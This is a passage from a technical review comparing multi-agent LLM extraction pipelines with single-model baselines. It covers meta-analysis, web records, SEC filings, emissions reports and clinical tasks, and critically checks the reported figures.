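The critics described so far work on single sentences or short passages. A meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies into one estimate, needs comparable records from different documents. *AutoMETA* (Lee and Ryu, 2026) assigns one agent to each study. The agent extracts the figures with page references, receives comments from the other agents, rereads its study and revises its record. A program then pools the results. A set of coded rules (the protocol) checks units, thresholds and missing counts throughout. The baseline is one model that works through all the studies in turn under the same protocol, without comments or revision.

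Lee and Ryu used GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini on eight cardiology meta-analyses from 2004, covering 114 studies, and ran each test ten times. The median error against the published estimates was 6.4% for the agents and 34.0% for the single model, while the mean errors were 40.0% and 38.5%. The agents did much better on a typical meta-analysis but were far off on a few, usually because a model had converted units wrongly. The mean therefore matters more to anyone who needs every estimate to be usable.

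Without critique and revision, the agents' median error was 12.4%. Most of the improvement over the single model therefore came from combining one agent per study with the protocol, rather than from critique. Without critique or the protocol, the agents' median error was 28.1%, compared with 22.6% for a single model without the protocol, although that single model seems to have completed the full analysis for only some of the papers.

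One drawback of critique was that agents tended to drop studies whose records drew repeated objections, which left only two or three studies in some meta-analyses. In one case, the two remaining studies gave an I² (the share of the variation between studies that goes beyond chance) of 86%, compared with 0% in the published analysis. Overall, 88% of records passed the protocol's checks with critique and 87% without it, though critique raised the share by 8 to 15 percentage points on difficult papers.

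Lee and Ryu illustrate the process with a trace in which a critic notices a threshold of 0.70 where the protocol requires 0.50. The other agent corrects the threshold, leaves the four patient counts as they were and changes the log odds ratio from 1.21 to 0.94. But a log odds ratio depends only on those counts, and the printed ones give

ln(42 × 68 / (7 × 9)) = 3.8

The trace may be a simplified illustration. If it is real, the critic caught a wrong label but missed a wrong result that one line of code would have detected.

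*The AI Committee* (Vallabhaneni, Berkane and Majumder, 2025) starts from records that a person or another system has already collected from the web. The first agent reads ten rows and writes rules for the dataset. Another rejects off-topic records. Two more classify the layout of the web page and the reliability of its publisher, and a fact checker compares the record with the page. Ordinary code then accepts or rejects the record based on their reports. A formatting agent puts accepted records into the required form. Rejected records go to a remediation agent, an editor that can correct a value from the page or look up a missing figure on the web. A modified fact checker then examines the repair. Further steps search the page for new records, remove duplicates and reject implausible values.

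The test set held 303 records about natural disasters, police misconduct and downloads of Covid-tracing apps, and three public health researchers prepared the reference answers. The system had an F1 of 85.1 with GPT-4o-mini, while a single agent with one long prompt had 71.0 with GPT-5. When both ran on GPT-5, the difference shrank from 14.1 points to 8.7.

| Agent removed (GPT-4o-mini) | Precision | Recall | F1 |
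|---|---|---|---|
| none | 92.7 | 78.7 | 85.1 |
| fact checker | 92.4 | 76.6 | 83.8 |
| remediation agent | 95.9 | 66.7 | 78.7 |
| relevance check | 78.9 | 68.1 | 73.1 |
| formatter | 92.1 | 41.1 | 56.9 |

Removing the fact checker, which Vallabhaneni and colleagues call the centrepiece of the pipeline, lowered F1 by 1.3 points. If the reference set had 141 records, which fits all the recall figures, this removal lost three of them. The editor helped more, recovering 17 records but slightly lowering precision. The formatter had by far the largest effect. It turns text into numbers and writes dates in the standard form, and a program could do much of that work.

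The fact checker may matter more than the 1.3-point difference suggests, because other agents can compensate for its removal. Without it, the system's recall on records that needed repair fell from 78% to 58%. A reduced version of the fact checker did worse than none, with an F1 of 73.3, which is consistent with the break-even condition, under which a poor critic can be worse than no critic.

### What a builder's own test can establish

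Ablations are the most informative part of these papers. They remove an agent and keep the model, data and scoring the same, so a drop in performance that recurs across datasets is good evidence that the agent contributes something to that system. Comparisons with a baseline are weaker evidence, mainly because builders have more reason to improve their own prompts than the baseline's. Vallabhaneni and colleagues acknowledge that they refined their prompts on GPT-4o-mini over many attempts. With GPT-5, a much stronger model, the same prompts gave an F1 of 79.7, which is 5.4 points lower than with GPT-4o-mini.

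Huang and colleagues compared their system with CrossAgentIE, which they had to rebuild from its description because its code was not public. Lu and colleagues had presented CrossAgentIE as an improvement for both entities and relations, but the rebuilt version averaged a partial F1 of 11.5 on relations, well below the 18.5 of a single prompt. Readers can't tell from the published average whether debate doesn't help with relations or the rebuilt version lacks something the original had.

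The agents in *MASTE* also make four calls per sentence, compared with one for the plain prompt. A vote over four runs of the single prompt would be a fairer baseline, but none of the comparisons above included this. Huang and colleagues come closest to a fair account of computing use by counting tokens. On two relation datasets, SMADE-IE used 22% and 41% fewer tokens than the single prompt, so extra computing can't explain its lead there. On one entity dataset, it used more than five times as many.

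Several of the tests are also small. AutoMETA's median error comes from eight meta-analyses, so it depends on the middle two, and the middle half of the errors ran from 3.9% to 45%. The samples for SMADE-IE were larger, but Huang and colleagues note that they did not measure the sampling uncertainty. Li and colleagues count GAMA as the best method in four of six tests, but two of those wins were by 0.04 and 0.2 points.

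*STRUCTSENSE* (Chhetri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for scientific papers whose extractor combines a language model with five smaller models for recognising names. A program discards any name that does not appear in the source. An alignment agent then looks up each remaining name in ontologies, which are standard vocabularies with defined relationships, so that it links "cortex" in a neuroscience paper to a brain region and not to a layer of plant tissue. A judge gives each item a score from 0 to 1 with a short explanation, and a feedback agent applies corrections that a person writes in plain language.

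Chhetri and colleagues had no human annotations for the names in three neuroscience papers, so they built a reference from labels on which at least 70% of the models agreed and added rules based on expert knowledge. GPT-4o-mini matched this reference on 59% of the names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite on 69% and a Qwen model on 75%. Such a reference will count some of the models' shared errors as correct.

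The other tests had firmer references. On a 33-item questionnaire, GPT-4o-mini scored 100% and Gemini 91.2%, while Qwen timed out. Scores ranged from 86% to 93% when the system had to list the datasets, tools and web addresses in two papers. These figures don't show whether the judge helps, because Chhetri and colleagues report neither a single-prompt baseline nor a run without the judge.

Human feedback often failed to help in comparisons of runs with and without it. Feedback lowered Gemini's score on the questionnaire from 91.2% to 90.6%. On one of the two papers, its score fell from 85.9% to 75.8% because the system lost a mention of a tool while processing the feedback. An editor can evidently damage a record even when the criticism comes from a person. On disease names, Qwen's recall rose from 97.0% to 97.5% under lenient matching and fell slightly under strict matching.

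Finally, builders who find that their agents lose to a single prompt will probably change the system or not publish. Losses turn up more readily when a system serves as somebody else's baseline, as happened with CrossAgentIE and CMAS. Li and colleagues compared CMAS, an earlier multi-agent system, with CodeIE, which shows the model examples and asks for the answer as program code. CMAS scored lower in four of six tests, but it was at a disadvantage because its designers meant it to work without labelled examples. Such comparisons can also mislead, because the new system's builders have an interest in the results.

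### Traceability and maintenance

Builders also argue that using several agents has benefits besides accuracy. If each agent outputs a separate result, a reviewer can see where a value came from, and a developer can replace one part without changing the others. For each name, Chhetri and colleagues store which models found it, whether its ontology entry came from a lookup or from the language model's memory, and what the judge wrote about it. Lee and Ryu keep a log that links corrections to pages in the source.

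Intermediate results help developers diagnose errors. The four agents in *MASTE* extracted nothing from the sentence "It is fast and easy to use", although the reference contains a triplet about "use". The intermediate results show that the first agent had not recognised "use" as an aspect, so the developer knows which prompt to change. With a single call, the developer would see only the empty answer. The stored mappings in Chhetri and colleagues' system show that a lookup had matched COCO, an image dataset, to a species of magnolia.

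None of the builders measured whether these logs help reviewers find errors faster or developers spend less time on repairs. A single extractor can also ground its values, so some of the traceability doesn't require several agents. One of the judge's published remarks is "Perfect identification and mapping", which gives a reviewer nothing to check, and Chhetri and colleagues do not test whether low scores predict errors.

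The claim about maintenance also has a limit. Replacing one agent is easy, but a new model changes how all of them behave. The AI Committee's lower F1 with GPT-5 suggests that changing the model could mean adjusting about ten prompts, compared with one in a single-call system.

The table gives each system's main comparison. In none of them did the builders equalise computing cost.

| System and model | Baseline | Result, baseline → system | Computing cost equalised? |
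|---|---|---|---|
| MASTE, GPT-4o | one plain prompt | F1 31.0 → 67.3 | No: four calls against one |
| SMADE-IE, GPT-3.5 Turbo | one prompt for all types | partial F1 42.7 → 57.3 (entities), 18.5 → 22.4 (relations) | No: 0.6 to 5.3 times the baseline's tokens |
| GAMA, DeepSeek V4 Pro | best of three earlier methods | F1 +7.2, +6.1 and −2.1 on three datasets | No: cost not reported |
| GAMA, Gemini 3.1 Pro | best of three earlier methods | F1 +0.04, −2.9 and +0.2 on the same datasets | No: cost not reported |
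| AutoMETA, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini | one model reading all studies | median error 34.0% → 6.4%, mean error 38.5% → 40.0% | No: extra rounds of critique and revision |
| AI Committee, GPT-5 | one agent with a long prompt, GPT-5 | F1 71.0 → 79.7 | No: $6.40 against $4.95 per dataset |
| StructSense, three models | none | no comparison | Not applicable |

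## Comparing agent arrangements on US company filings

Kulkarni and Kulkarni compared four ways of organising agents on the same documents, whereas the developers in the previous section each tested one system against a baseline. They also recorded the cost of each arrangement, so their benchmark can be used to estimate how much a critic and an editor add. They used 10,000 filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC): annual reports (10-Ks), quarterly reports (10-Qs) and notices of major events (8-Ks). The schema has 25 fields on governance, executive pay and finances. The five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mixtral 8x22B, date from 2024 and are far less capable than today's.

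Several of the benchmark's figures are inconsistent with one another, and it has no single-call baseline. A much smaller experiment from Leiden University includes one and also tests checking separately from dividing the task.

### Four arrangements and their prices

The simplest arrangement is a chain, in which agents run in a fixed order and each passes its results to the next. In the parallel arrangement, several extractors work at the same time and a further step merges their results. The third has a supervisor, which assigns fields to worker agents and has them retry values that come back with low confidence. The fourth is the loop of critic and editor, with up to three rounds. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the results were:

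| Arrangement | F1 | Cost per filing | Median time | Tokens per filing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.903 | $0.187 | 38.7 s | 146,160 |
| Parallel extractors | 0.914 | $0.221 | 21.3 s | 172,930 |
| Supervisor and workers | 0.929 | $0.261 | 46.2 s | 203,120 |
| Critic-editor loop | 0.943 | $0.430 | 74.1 s | 321,610 |

If F1 is roughly the share of fields that are right, the loop gets one more field in 25 right than the chain and costs $0.243 more per filing. The supervisor gets about two thirds of that gain for $0.074 more than the chain, or 11 cents per additional correct field. Moving from the supervisor to the loop adds the remaining third for another $0.169, or 48 cents per additional correct field, which may still be cheaper than paying a person to find and fix the error.

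Most of the supervisor's advantage came from the retries. Without them, its F1 was 0.908 at a cost of $0.214, barely better than the chain. Retrying low-confidence values once raised F1 to 0.929 for another $0.047, or 9 cents per additional correct field, the cheapest of these improvements. Sending the retry to a stronger model gave an F1 of 0.931 at a cost of $0.258.

The choice of model mattered more than the arrangement. The supervisor scored 0.929 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.843 with Mixtral, a gap about twice the one between the chain and the loop.

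### Errors the loop removes and errors it adds

The loop's three checks (form, consistency between fields, and support in the filing) catch different errors. For example, a salary recorded in millions instead of thousands has a valid form, but it could fail the consistency check because total pay no longer equals the sum of salary, bonus and share awards. It could also fail the support check because the filing gives a different unit.

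Kulkarni and Kulkarni examined 500 errors by hand, 125 from each arrangement, and assigned each error to a cause. Their percentages are shares of each arrangement's own errors, so a cause's share can rise only because other errors have become rarer. Multiplying each share by the error rate, taken here as 1 − F1, estimates how many fields each cause affected.

| Cause | Share of chain's errors | Share of loop's errors | Chain, % of all fields | Loop, % of all fields |
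|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to link several tables | 28.4% | 8.7% | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Full year confused with quarter | 18.2% | 6.4% | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Wrong unit or scale | 14.7% | 4.2% | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Ambiguous disclosure | 3.0% | 39.3% | 0.3 | 2.2 |
| Failed coordination between agents | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| All other causes | 35.7% | 27.2% | 3.5 | 1.6 |

Ambiguous disclosures therefore caused more errors in absolute terms as well, affecting about 2.2% of fields with the loop and 0.3% with the chain. The supervisor, which also retries values, was in between at 1.1%. Coordination failures, such as conflicting or corrupted messages, are discussed later with the other handoff errors. Compared with the chain, the loop removed 6.8 percentage points of other errors, but ambiguous disclosures and coordination failures together added 2.8 points, which reduced its overall gain to 4 points.

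Kulkarni and Kulkarni attribute the errors on ambiguous text to oscillation, in which the loop switches between two readings and sometimes stops on the less likely one. Suppose a filing reports nine directors, two of whom took office after the year end, and the schema defines the field only as the number of directors. The extractor writes 9. The critic flags this because two directors joined after the year end, so the editor changes it to 7. In the next round, the critic flags 7 because the filing reports nine. Both numbers have the right form and some support in the text, so the three checks can't determine which is correct.

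A small calculation shows how much damage this can do. Suppose the extractor picks the right reading of such fields 80% of the time, the critic objects to either reading half the time, and the editor always switches after an objection. A correct first reading survives three rounds with probability 0.5 + 0.5³ = 0.625, because the critic either accepts it at once or accepts it when it returns in the third round. An incorrect first reading ends up correct with probability 0.375. Overall accuracy is then

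0.8 × 0.625 + 0.2 × 0.375 = 0.575

so revision lowers accuracy on these fields from 80% to 57.5%. As with the repeated-round limit described earlier, extra rounds do harm when the first answer is better than the critic's judgement of it.

Experiments on maths show similar reversals. *Instruct-of-Reflection* (2025) found that GPT-3.5's answers to school maths problems switched between right and wrong over several rounds. Changes from right to wrong were often at least as common as the reverse, though outside feedback made them rarer. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) had better results on reasoning tasks. Answers still changed in both directions, but further rounds kept correcting errors and did limited damage. A majority vote over several refined answers helped suppress isolated bad changes. On an ambiguous filing, however, a vote would only show which reading the model produces most often.

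A different stopping rule might help more than choosing the version with the highest confidence after three rounds. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) proposes ending verification when the result stabilises, without relying on the model's stated confidence. In extraction, a program could track each field and stop when it returns to a value the editor had already replaced. The program could then send both values to a person, who may well find that the schema needs a clearer definition.

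The error coding supports the oscillation explanation only indirectly, because it counts wrong values and their presumed causes, not reversals. A coder who sees the loop's successive versions may readily attribute a mistake to an ambiguous passage. If the chain made the same mistake, the coder might instead attribute it to a confused year or a restated figure.

The percentages also don't correspond to whole numbers of errors. In a sample of 125, 3.0% would be 3.75 errors and 39.3% would be 49.1. Weighting could explain the fractions. Kulkarni and Kulkarni mention 12 causes, but the ten they list already add up to 100%. The difference between 3.0% and 39.3% is too large to be chance in samples of this size, but the estimates in the table are rough.

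### When the loop runs out of time

These scores come from tests in which the loop had time to finish. Kulkarni and Kulkarni then raised the number of filings per day on a fixed cluster of eight machines. The loop scored 0.943 at 1,000 filings a day. It was still the best arrangement at 25,000, with 0.924, but fell to 0.898 at 50,000, below both the supervisor and the parallel extractors. At 100,000 it came last with 0.871, while the chain had dropped only from 0.903 to 0.886.

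They attribute the fall to timeouts. Filings wait in a queue, and the system cuts off correction rounds that take too long. The loop is vulnerable because its running time varies with the number of rounds. The slowest 1% of filings took more than 247 seconds in the loop and 89 in the chain. Under the heaviest load, the interrupted loop also scored lower than a chain with no loop, so developers can't assume that a loop cut short will at least match one.

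Users with more computing capacity, or who can run the job overnight, could avoid much of this loss. At the median time of 74 seconds per filing, processing 100,000 a day requires only about 86 in progress at once. The corpus has 10,000 filings, so the heaviest test must have reused each one about ten times or simulated the load. Kulkarni and Kulkarni recommend the chain for loads above 75,000 filings a day on limited hardware, although the parallel extractors scored higher than the chain at 100,000 (0.898 against 0.886).

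### Claims that do not match the tables

One of the benchmark's main conclusions is that a cheaper version of the supervisor recovers 89% of the loop's accuracy gain at 1.15 times the chain's cost. This version reuses earlier results, sends simple fields to Mixtral and adjusts when to retry. In the results table, it has an F1 of 0.924 and costs $0.148 per filing. Its share of the gain is therefore

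(0.924 − 0.903) / (0.943 − 0.903) = 52.5%

and its cost is 0.79 times the chain's, not 1.15. So the table shows a smaller accuracy gain than Kulkarni and Kulkarni claim, but also a lower cost. An arrangement that is both cheaper and more accurate than the chain would still be attractive.

The score of 0.924 for all three changes together is hard to explain. Sending simple fields to Mixtral, without the other two changes, gave 0.912 at $0.127. When tested separately, reusing results slightly lowered accuracy and the new retry rule left it unchanged, while each reduced costs. Yet all three together scored higher and cost more than the Mixtral change alone.

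The reported costs don't match the token counts at list prices either. Kulkarni and Kulkarni used prices from January 2025, when Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At those rates, the chain would have cost $0.48 per filing instead of $0.187. All four reported costs are about 40% of the list price, so the ratios between them should hold. A discount for repeated input may explain the difference. Without a discount, the additional correct field from the loop would cost about $0.59 instead of $0.24.

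Judging by the token counts, the chain's agents probably saw only parts of the filing. If every agent had received the whole filing along with the earlier results, the chain should have read at least as much text as the parallel extractors, but it used 16% fewer input tokens. Kulkarni and Kulkarni attribute the parallel arrangement's extra tokens to overlapping text. Seeing only parts of the filing could explain the chain's most common error, the failure to link tables. If so, some of the loop's advantage may come from looking at more of the document, which a single call could also do.

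### The missing single-call baseline

Kulkarni and Kulkarni never ran that single call, although it was feasible. Even combined, the inputs to the chain's agents averaged 142,340 tokens, below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's limit of 200,000 per request. Their benchmark therefore ranks the four arrangements without showing whether any of them beats one well-prompted model.

They cite a field-level accuracy of 85% to 92% for single models on SEC filings, but their source, *FinBen* (Xie, Han and colleagues, 2024), gives no such figure in its main results. On its information extraction tasks, GPT-4's F1 ranged from zero for labelling numbers to 0.83 for names in financial agreements. These tasks differ from filling a 25-field record, so the scores can't replace the missing baseline.

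In other studies, single calls work well with some schemas and fail with others. Ferguson and colleagues asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to fill 369 fields from each of seven 10-K and 10-Q filings. None of the 42 attempts produced a valid record, but in 20 the fault was a trailing comma, which a program could have removed. On long credit agreements with only 13 fields, the four models that could read the files got 81% to 87% of the fields right. The correct records for the large schema averaged about 24,400 tokens, and Ferguson and colleagues conclude that output length matters more than document length. With 25 fields, the output would usually be short.

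*Resolving the Missing Financial Data Crisis* (Nair and Shraga, 2026) tested a single model by giving it a short passage from a 10-K and asking for one item at a time. An answer counted as right only if the amount, the year and a flag for group-wide figures all matched. Qwen 2.5 14B scored an F1 of 83% on cash but 28% on credit facilities. The larger Llama 3.3 70B scored 72% and 42% on the same items, and 77% on research spending. These are small, older models, and each test had only 47 to 100 passages. Still, the scores vary enough to show that a baseline has to use the same fields and filings as the system under test.

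Nair and Shraga also found that longer instructions can make extraction worse. When they told Llama 3 8B which kinds of figure to ignore, its F1 on short-term debt fell from 40% to 31% because it began to reject correct values. A single-call baseline therefore needs a prompt developed specifically for it, since pasting together several agents' instructions could understate its performance.

Fifteen of the 25 fields concern governance or executive pay, which a 10-K often doesn't cover. In an SEC staff answer reproduced by PwC, for example, a company plans to take its executive pay disclosure from a proxy statement, a document for shareholders that it will file later. The corpus has no proxy statements, so the right answer to a pay field for such a 10-K is null, and scores depend on whether the researchers count a correct null as a success. The estimate of one more correct field in 25 assumes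 that a typical filing contains all 25.

### Splitting the task or checking the result

In a Leiden bachelor's thesis, *Scaling Archival Research with Agentic AI*, Molnár (2026) used a language model to extract companies' management teams from the S-1, the registration statement a US company files before selling shares to the public. A program first isolated the section on management, and the model then had to list each executive and director and classify their roles and ranks.

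The experiment tested four arrangements, using two extraction methods, each with and without a critic. One method used a single prompt for the whole task, while the other used one call to list the people and a second to classify them. The critic compared the result with the source and could send its objections back for a new extraction, with a limit of three attempts. The single-prompt version without a critic is the single-call baseline that the larger benchmark lacks. All agents used Qwen2.5 7B, a small model that ran on local hardware with a context window of 8,192 tokens.

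Molnár sampled 150 companies. Eleven had no reference data and two failed in every version, which left 137. The F1 scores below measure whether the system found the right people. The first set of scores covers the 110 companies for which all four versions returned a record. The second covers all 137 and counts a missing record as zero.

| Version | F1, 110 companies | F1, 137 companies | No output | Time per company | Tokens per company |
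|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot, no critic | 0.589 | 0.473 | 27 | 26.3 s | 4,400 |
| One-shot, critic | 0.603 | 0.484 | 27 | 71.6 s | 16,500 |
| Split task, no critic | 0.615 | 0.632 | 0 | 52.8 s | 12,900 |
| Split task, critic | 0.609 | 0.618 | 0 | 121.6 s | 34,400 |

Splitting the task improved F1, mainly by preventing failures. Without a critic, the gain across all 137 companies was 0.159 (95% confidence interval 0.112 to 0.215). On the 110 companies where every version worked, the gain was only 0.026, and the interval (0.003 to 0.051) barely excluded zero. Most of the one-shot failures occurred because the context window could not hold both the management section and the long prompt, which included the full classification scheme. Molnár expects the gap to narrow or disappear with a larger window, and current models have far larger ones.

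The critic made no detectable difference to accuracy. On the 110 companies, it changed F1 by +0.014 with the one-shot extractor and by −0.006 with the split one, and both intervals included zero. It multiplied token use by 3.8 and 2.7, respectively. It couldn't help with the 27 failures, which left no record to check.

The critic ordered a new extraction after 64% of its checks on the one-shot records and 76% of those on the split records. Yet F1 stayed the same for 92 of the 110 companies with the one-shot extractor and 88 with the split extractor. Molnár suggests that the new extractions found some missing executives but also added people who were not executives. The scores don't support this explanation, because precision rose slightly with both extractors, and recall fell from 0.543 to 0.534 with the split extractor.

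Two other explanations fit the results better. The critic and extractor were the same small model reading the same section, and the reference answers included executives named only elsewhere in the filing. Neither agent could find those people, so recall stayed near 0.5 however often the extraction ran. The critic's confidence scores were also unreliable. Between 16% and 22% of them were exactly 0.85, the acceptance threshold Molnár took from Kulkarni and Kulkarni.

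The experiment can't rule out a useful effect from adding the critic to the one-shot extractor. The interval for that effect reaches +0.039, almost the 0.04 by which Kulkarni and Kulkarni's loop beat their chain. With the split extractor, it reaches only +0.015. Molnár attributes the difference between the two studies to model size and suggests repeating the experiment with models of up to 70 billion parameters. But the comparisons also differ, because Molnár added a critic to an otherwise unchanged extractor, while Kulkarni and Kulkarni compared a loop with a chain whose agents may never have seen the whole filing.

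## Matched comparisons with a single model

Molnár's single-call baseline used a small model with a short context window. In *Scope3Trace*, Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran a matched comparison with a larger model on a similar task. Three teams of agents got fewer reports right than a single call to the same model. A fourth team, in which ordinary code checks every number, did far better than the single call.

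### Emissions figures from 200 sustainability reports

The task is to find a company's greenhouse gas emissions in its sustainability report. Companies divide these emissions into Scope 1 (their own operations), Scope 2 (the energy they buy) and Scope 3 (suppliers, customers and the rest of the value chain), and may split Scope 3 into 15 categories. The figures appear in tables, footnotes and running text, often for several years. Annotators labelled 686 totals and 1,266 category figures in the test set of 200 reports from 180 organisations.

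Each team had one agent to find the relevant passages, one to extract the values and one to verify them. Zheng and colleagues modelled the first three teams on the frameworks AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT, in which agents exchange messages. All the teams used GPT-4o at temperature zero, with the same roles and prompts. The single call received the whole PDF.

| System (all GPT-4o) | F1, Scope 1 totals | F1, Scope 3 categories | Exact match |
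|---|---|---|---|
| Single call on the PDF | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| AutoGen-style team | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| CrewAI-style team | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| MetaGPT-style team | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| Scope3Trace | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Scope3Trace without page selection | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Scope3Trace without evidence checks | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Scope3Trace without table reconstruction | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

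Exact match here seems to count whole reports, since Scope3Trace made errors in 8 of the 200 and scored 0.96. If so, the single call got about 144 reports right and the AutoGen-style team about 96. The gap is much smaller for individual values. The MetaGPT-style team's F1 on Scope 1 totals was one point below the single call's, but its exact match was 13 points lower. A few extra errors can produce this difference if each is in an otherwise correct report, and overwriting could easily cause such errors.

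Zheng and colleagues blame overwriting. When they inspected the failed records, they found that conversation among the agents had repeatedly led them to replace correct values during the verification round. They don't report how many times this happened, so it isn't clear how much of the 13 to 24 points overwriting explains.

They also checked whether their own versions of the frameworks were poor copies. The official AutoGen and CrewAI libraries scored 0.50 and 0.53 in the same set-up, close to the scores of those versions. They could not adapt MetaGPT's library to this task without rewriting its core, because it has a built-in procedure for writing software.

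The inputs may have differed, however, since Zheng and colleagues do not say whether the conversing teams read the PDF or text from optical character recognition (OCR). A baseline that read OCR text one page at a time scored only 0.61, about the same as the MetaGPT-style team. But a pipeline that searched the text for relevant pages and gave the model only those scored 0.71, so working from text probably doesn't explain the whole loss.

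### Letting code check the numbers

Scope3Trace has the same three roles, but its agents don't hold open-ended conversations. Code parses the numbers, converts units, assigns categories and looks for each value in the OCR text. The verifying agent can flag a value and send it back, but can't change it. When Zheng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a Gemini model in the verifying role alone, exact match stayed at 0.96, perhaps because of this design.

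The break-even condition shows how an outside check can protect correct values. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, derives a version for systems in which every change must pass such a check. Let g be the share of good changes that pass and b the share of bad ones. In the notation used earlier, revision then helps when

d·r·g / (f·h·b) > (1 − e) / e

In the earlier example with a 3% error rate, the critic and editor repaired 9 values in 1,000 and spoiled about 24. Suppose a program now checks their changes and accepts 90% of the repairs but only 20% of the damaging changes. About 8 repairs and 5 damaged values remain, so accuracy rises from 0.970 to 0.973 instead of falling, even though the critic and editor are no better than before.

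The smallest achievable b depends on what the program checks. Checking that a number appears somewhere in the document stops invented figures and copying errors. It would not have stopped the wrong revenue figure of 398.1 in the opening example, because that figure is the previous year's revenue and is also in the text. A program that also matched the figure to its column heading could have caught the error, but only if OCR had kept the table intact.

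This fits the ablations, in which exact match fell most without table reconstruction, the step where the model helps rebuild rows and columns from the scanned text. Without that step, exact match was only 3 points above the single call's, and without the evidence checks it was 6 points above. Removing page selection lowered exact match by 8 points, or about 16 reports, although Zheng and colleagues say that it mainly saves computation.

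The paper attributes Scope3Trace's advantage to its coded rules, not to the division of labour among agents. The experiment can't fully settle this because it didn't test a single extractor with the same reconstructed tables and coded checks. If that setup also scored 0.96, the extra agents would be unnecessary.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning in the single call did not close the gap. A prompt that told the model to find the page, read the table and then extract the value raised F1 on categories from 0.79 to 0.85 but lowered exact match from 0.72 to 0.67. Zheng and colleagues suggest that longer reasoning gives the model more chances to miscopy a number. Scores varied by 0.03 to 0.04 between runs, so the drop in exact match may be partly noise.

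Scope3Trace cost $0.385 per report and the single call cost $0.351, so extra spending can't explain much of Scope3Trace's lead. The CrewAI-style and MetaGPT-style teams cost more than either ($0.43 and $0.45). These costs come from ten reports, on which the single call's exact match was 0.82, so Scope3Trace's margin over a single call may depend a good deal on the choice of reports.

The researchers built both their own system and the baselines. They developed the prompts for their own pipeline, using 20 other reports, so the prompts may suit agents in free conversation less well. The annotators included co-authors, but two outsiders relabelled 30 reports with similar agreement. The finished system also scored 0.93 on another 30 reports from companies it had not seen. Today's models may overwrite fewer values than GPT-4o, so the reason the teams lost is more informative than the size of their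 loss.

### Giving each task its own context

Klang, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrated multi agents sustain accuracy under clinical-scale workloads*, found that several agents did much better than one, but none of the agents was a critic. They gave models batches of 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 clinical tasks. Each task required research abstracts, a drug dose or fields from a hospital discharge note. In one arrangement, a single agent received the whole batch and could use every tool. In the other, an orchestrator sent each task to a separate worker with one tool and then merged the answers. They scored answers by exact match.

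| Batch size | One agent, accuracy | Separate workers, accuracy | One agent, tokens | Separate workers, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks | 73.1% | 90.6% | 25,000 | 3,700 |
| 80 tasks | 16.6% | 65.3% | 3.9 million | 60,000 |

The accuracies are averages over four models, and the token counts are for GPT-4.1 mini. The main results pool the three kinds of task and don't report accuracy for extraction separately. The difference between the two arrangements was significant for batches of more than ten tasks. With GPT-4.1 mini, the best of the four models, the separate workers stayed between 91.4% and 96% at every load, while the single agent fell from 96% to 33.9%.

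The workers used about 750 tokens per task at both loads. The single agent's use rose from 5,000 to almost 49,000, probably because it reread a growing history at every step. Many of the larger single-agent batches with Llama 2 70B and Qwen3 8B also failed without returning valid JSON, so the pooled accuracies reflect failed runs as well as wrong answers.

This experiment tests whether unrelated tasks interfere with one another when they share a context. The result is a good reason not to put 80 discharge notes in one prompt. It doesn't show whether a critic helps, because nobody checked or revised an answer. A short program could also send each note to the model in a separate request, and the workers were already close to that single-call baseline.

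Sharing a context is harder to avoid when one record draws on many documents. In Zhang, Mei and colleagues' *FlyAOC* (2026), agents had to search a collection of 16,898 papers for the functions, sites of activity and alternative names of 100 fruit-fly genes. In one arrangement, a single agent kept all the retrieved papers in its context. In the other, an orchestrator sent papers to subagents and received only the annotations they extracted. Both used GPT-5 mini, the same tools and the same limit on the number of papers.

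With 16 papers per gene, the subagents' answers were closer to the reference for 30% of annotations and the single agent's for 14%, and the rest were ties. The single agent cost more at every limit. A cheaper fixed pipeline also read papers separately, but it recovered fewer names and sites of activity, partly because it could not change its search after finding a new name for the gene. So the orchestrator seems to have helped in some way beyond separating the contexts. The single agent may have done better when a subagent's summary left out a detail, or when it helped to see several papers together.

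*CIExMAS*, by Lautenbach and Hertling, tests a single agent and teams of agents on closed information extraction. This task turns a text into triples of subject, property and object, and each part must correspond to an entry in a knowledge base, here Wikidata. The single agent could search Wikidata, check whether a property accepts a given type of subject or object, and translate identifiers back into names. A three-agent network had the same tools but divided the work into extraction, mapping to Wikidata and validation. A third system had a supervisor with two subagents and no validation tools.

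| System (Llama 3.3 70B) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost for 50 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent with tools | 0.674 | 0.517 | 0.572 | $0.57 |
| Supervisor and two subagents | 0.519 | 0.675 | 0.572 | $0.74 |
| Network of three agents | 0.767 | 0.659 | 0.693 | $0.71 |

The network's lead of 0.121 over the single agent is the best evidence in this group that a team with a checking agent can beat one agent at extraction. But the network rarely sent work back for another round, so repeated criticism can't account for much of the lead. Narrower tasks and contexts may explain more of it. The researchers limited the context to 8,192 tokens, the same size that caused most of the one-shot failures in Molnár's experiment, and the network kept each agent's material short.

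The comparison covers only 50 texts, and the search index contained only the Wikidata entries needed for them, which made the mapping easier. Lautenbach and Hertling also revised the prompts by hand. Better prompts, error handling and search options raised the supervisor system's F1 from 0.233 to 0.572. This gain is almost three times the gap between the single agent and the network, so even a modest difference in how much work went into each system could affect the comparison.

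### Spending the same number of calls on one agent

A team usually makes several calls, but a single model can also use several calls to answer more than once. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, compared these options on a task similar to a critic's, checking credit assessment memos against six requirements. One agent checked all six in one call. In the team, three agents using the same model each checked two of the requirements, which were worded the same way.

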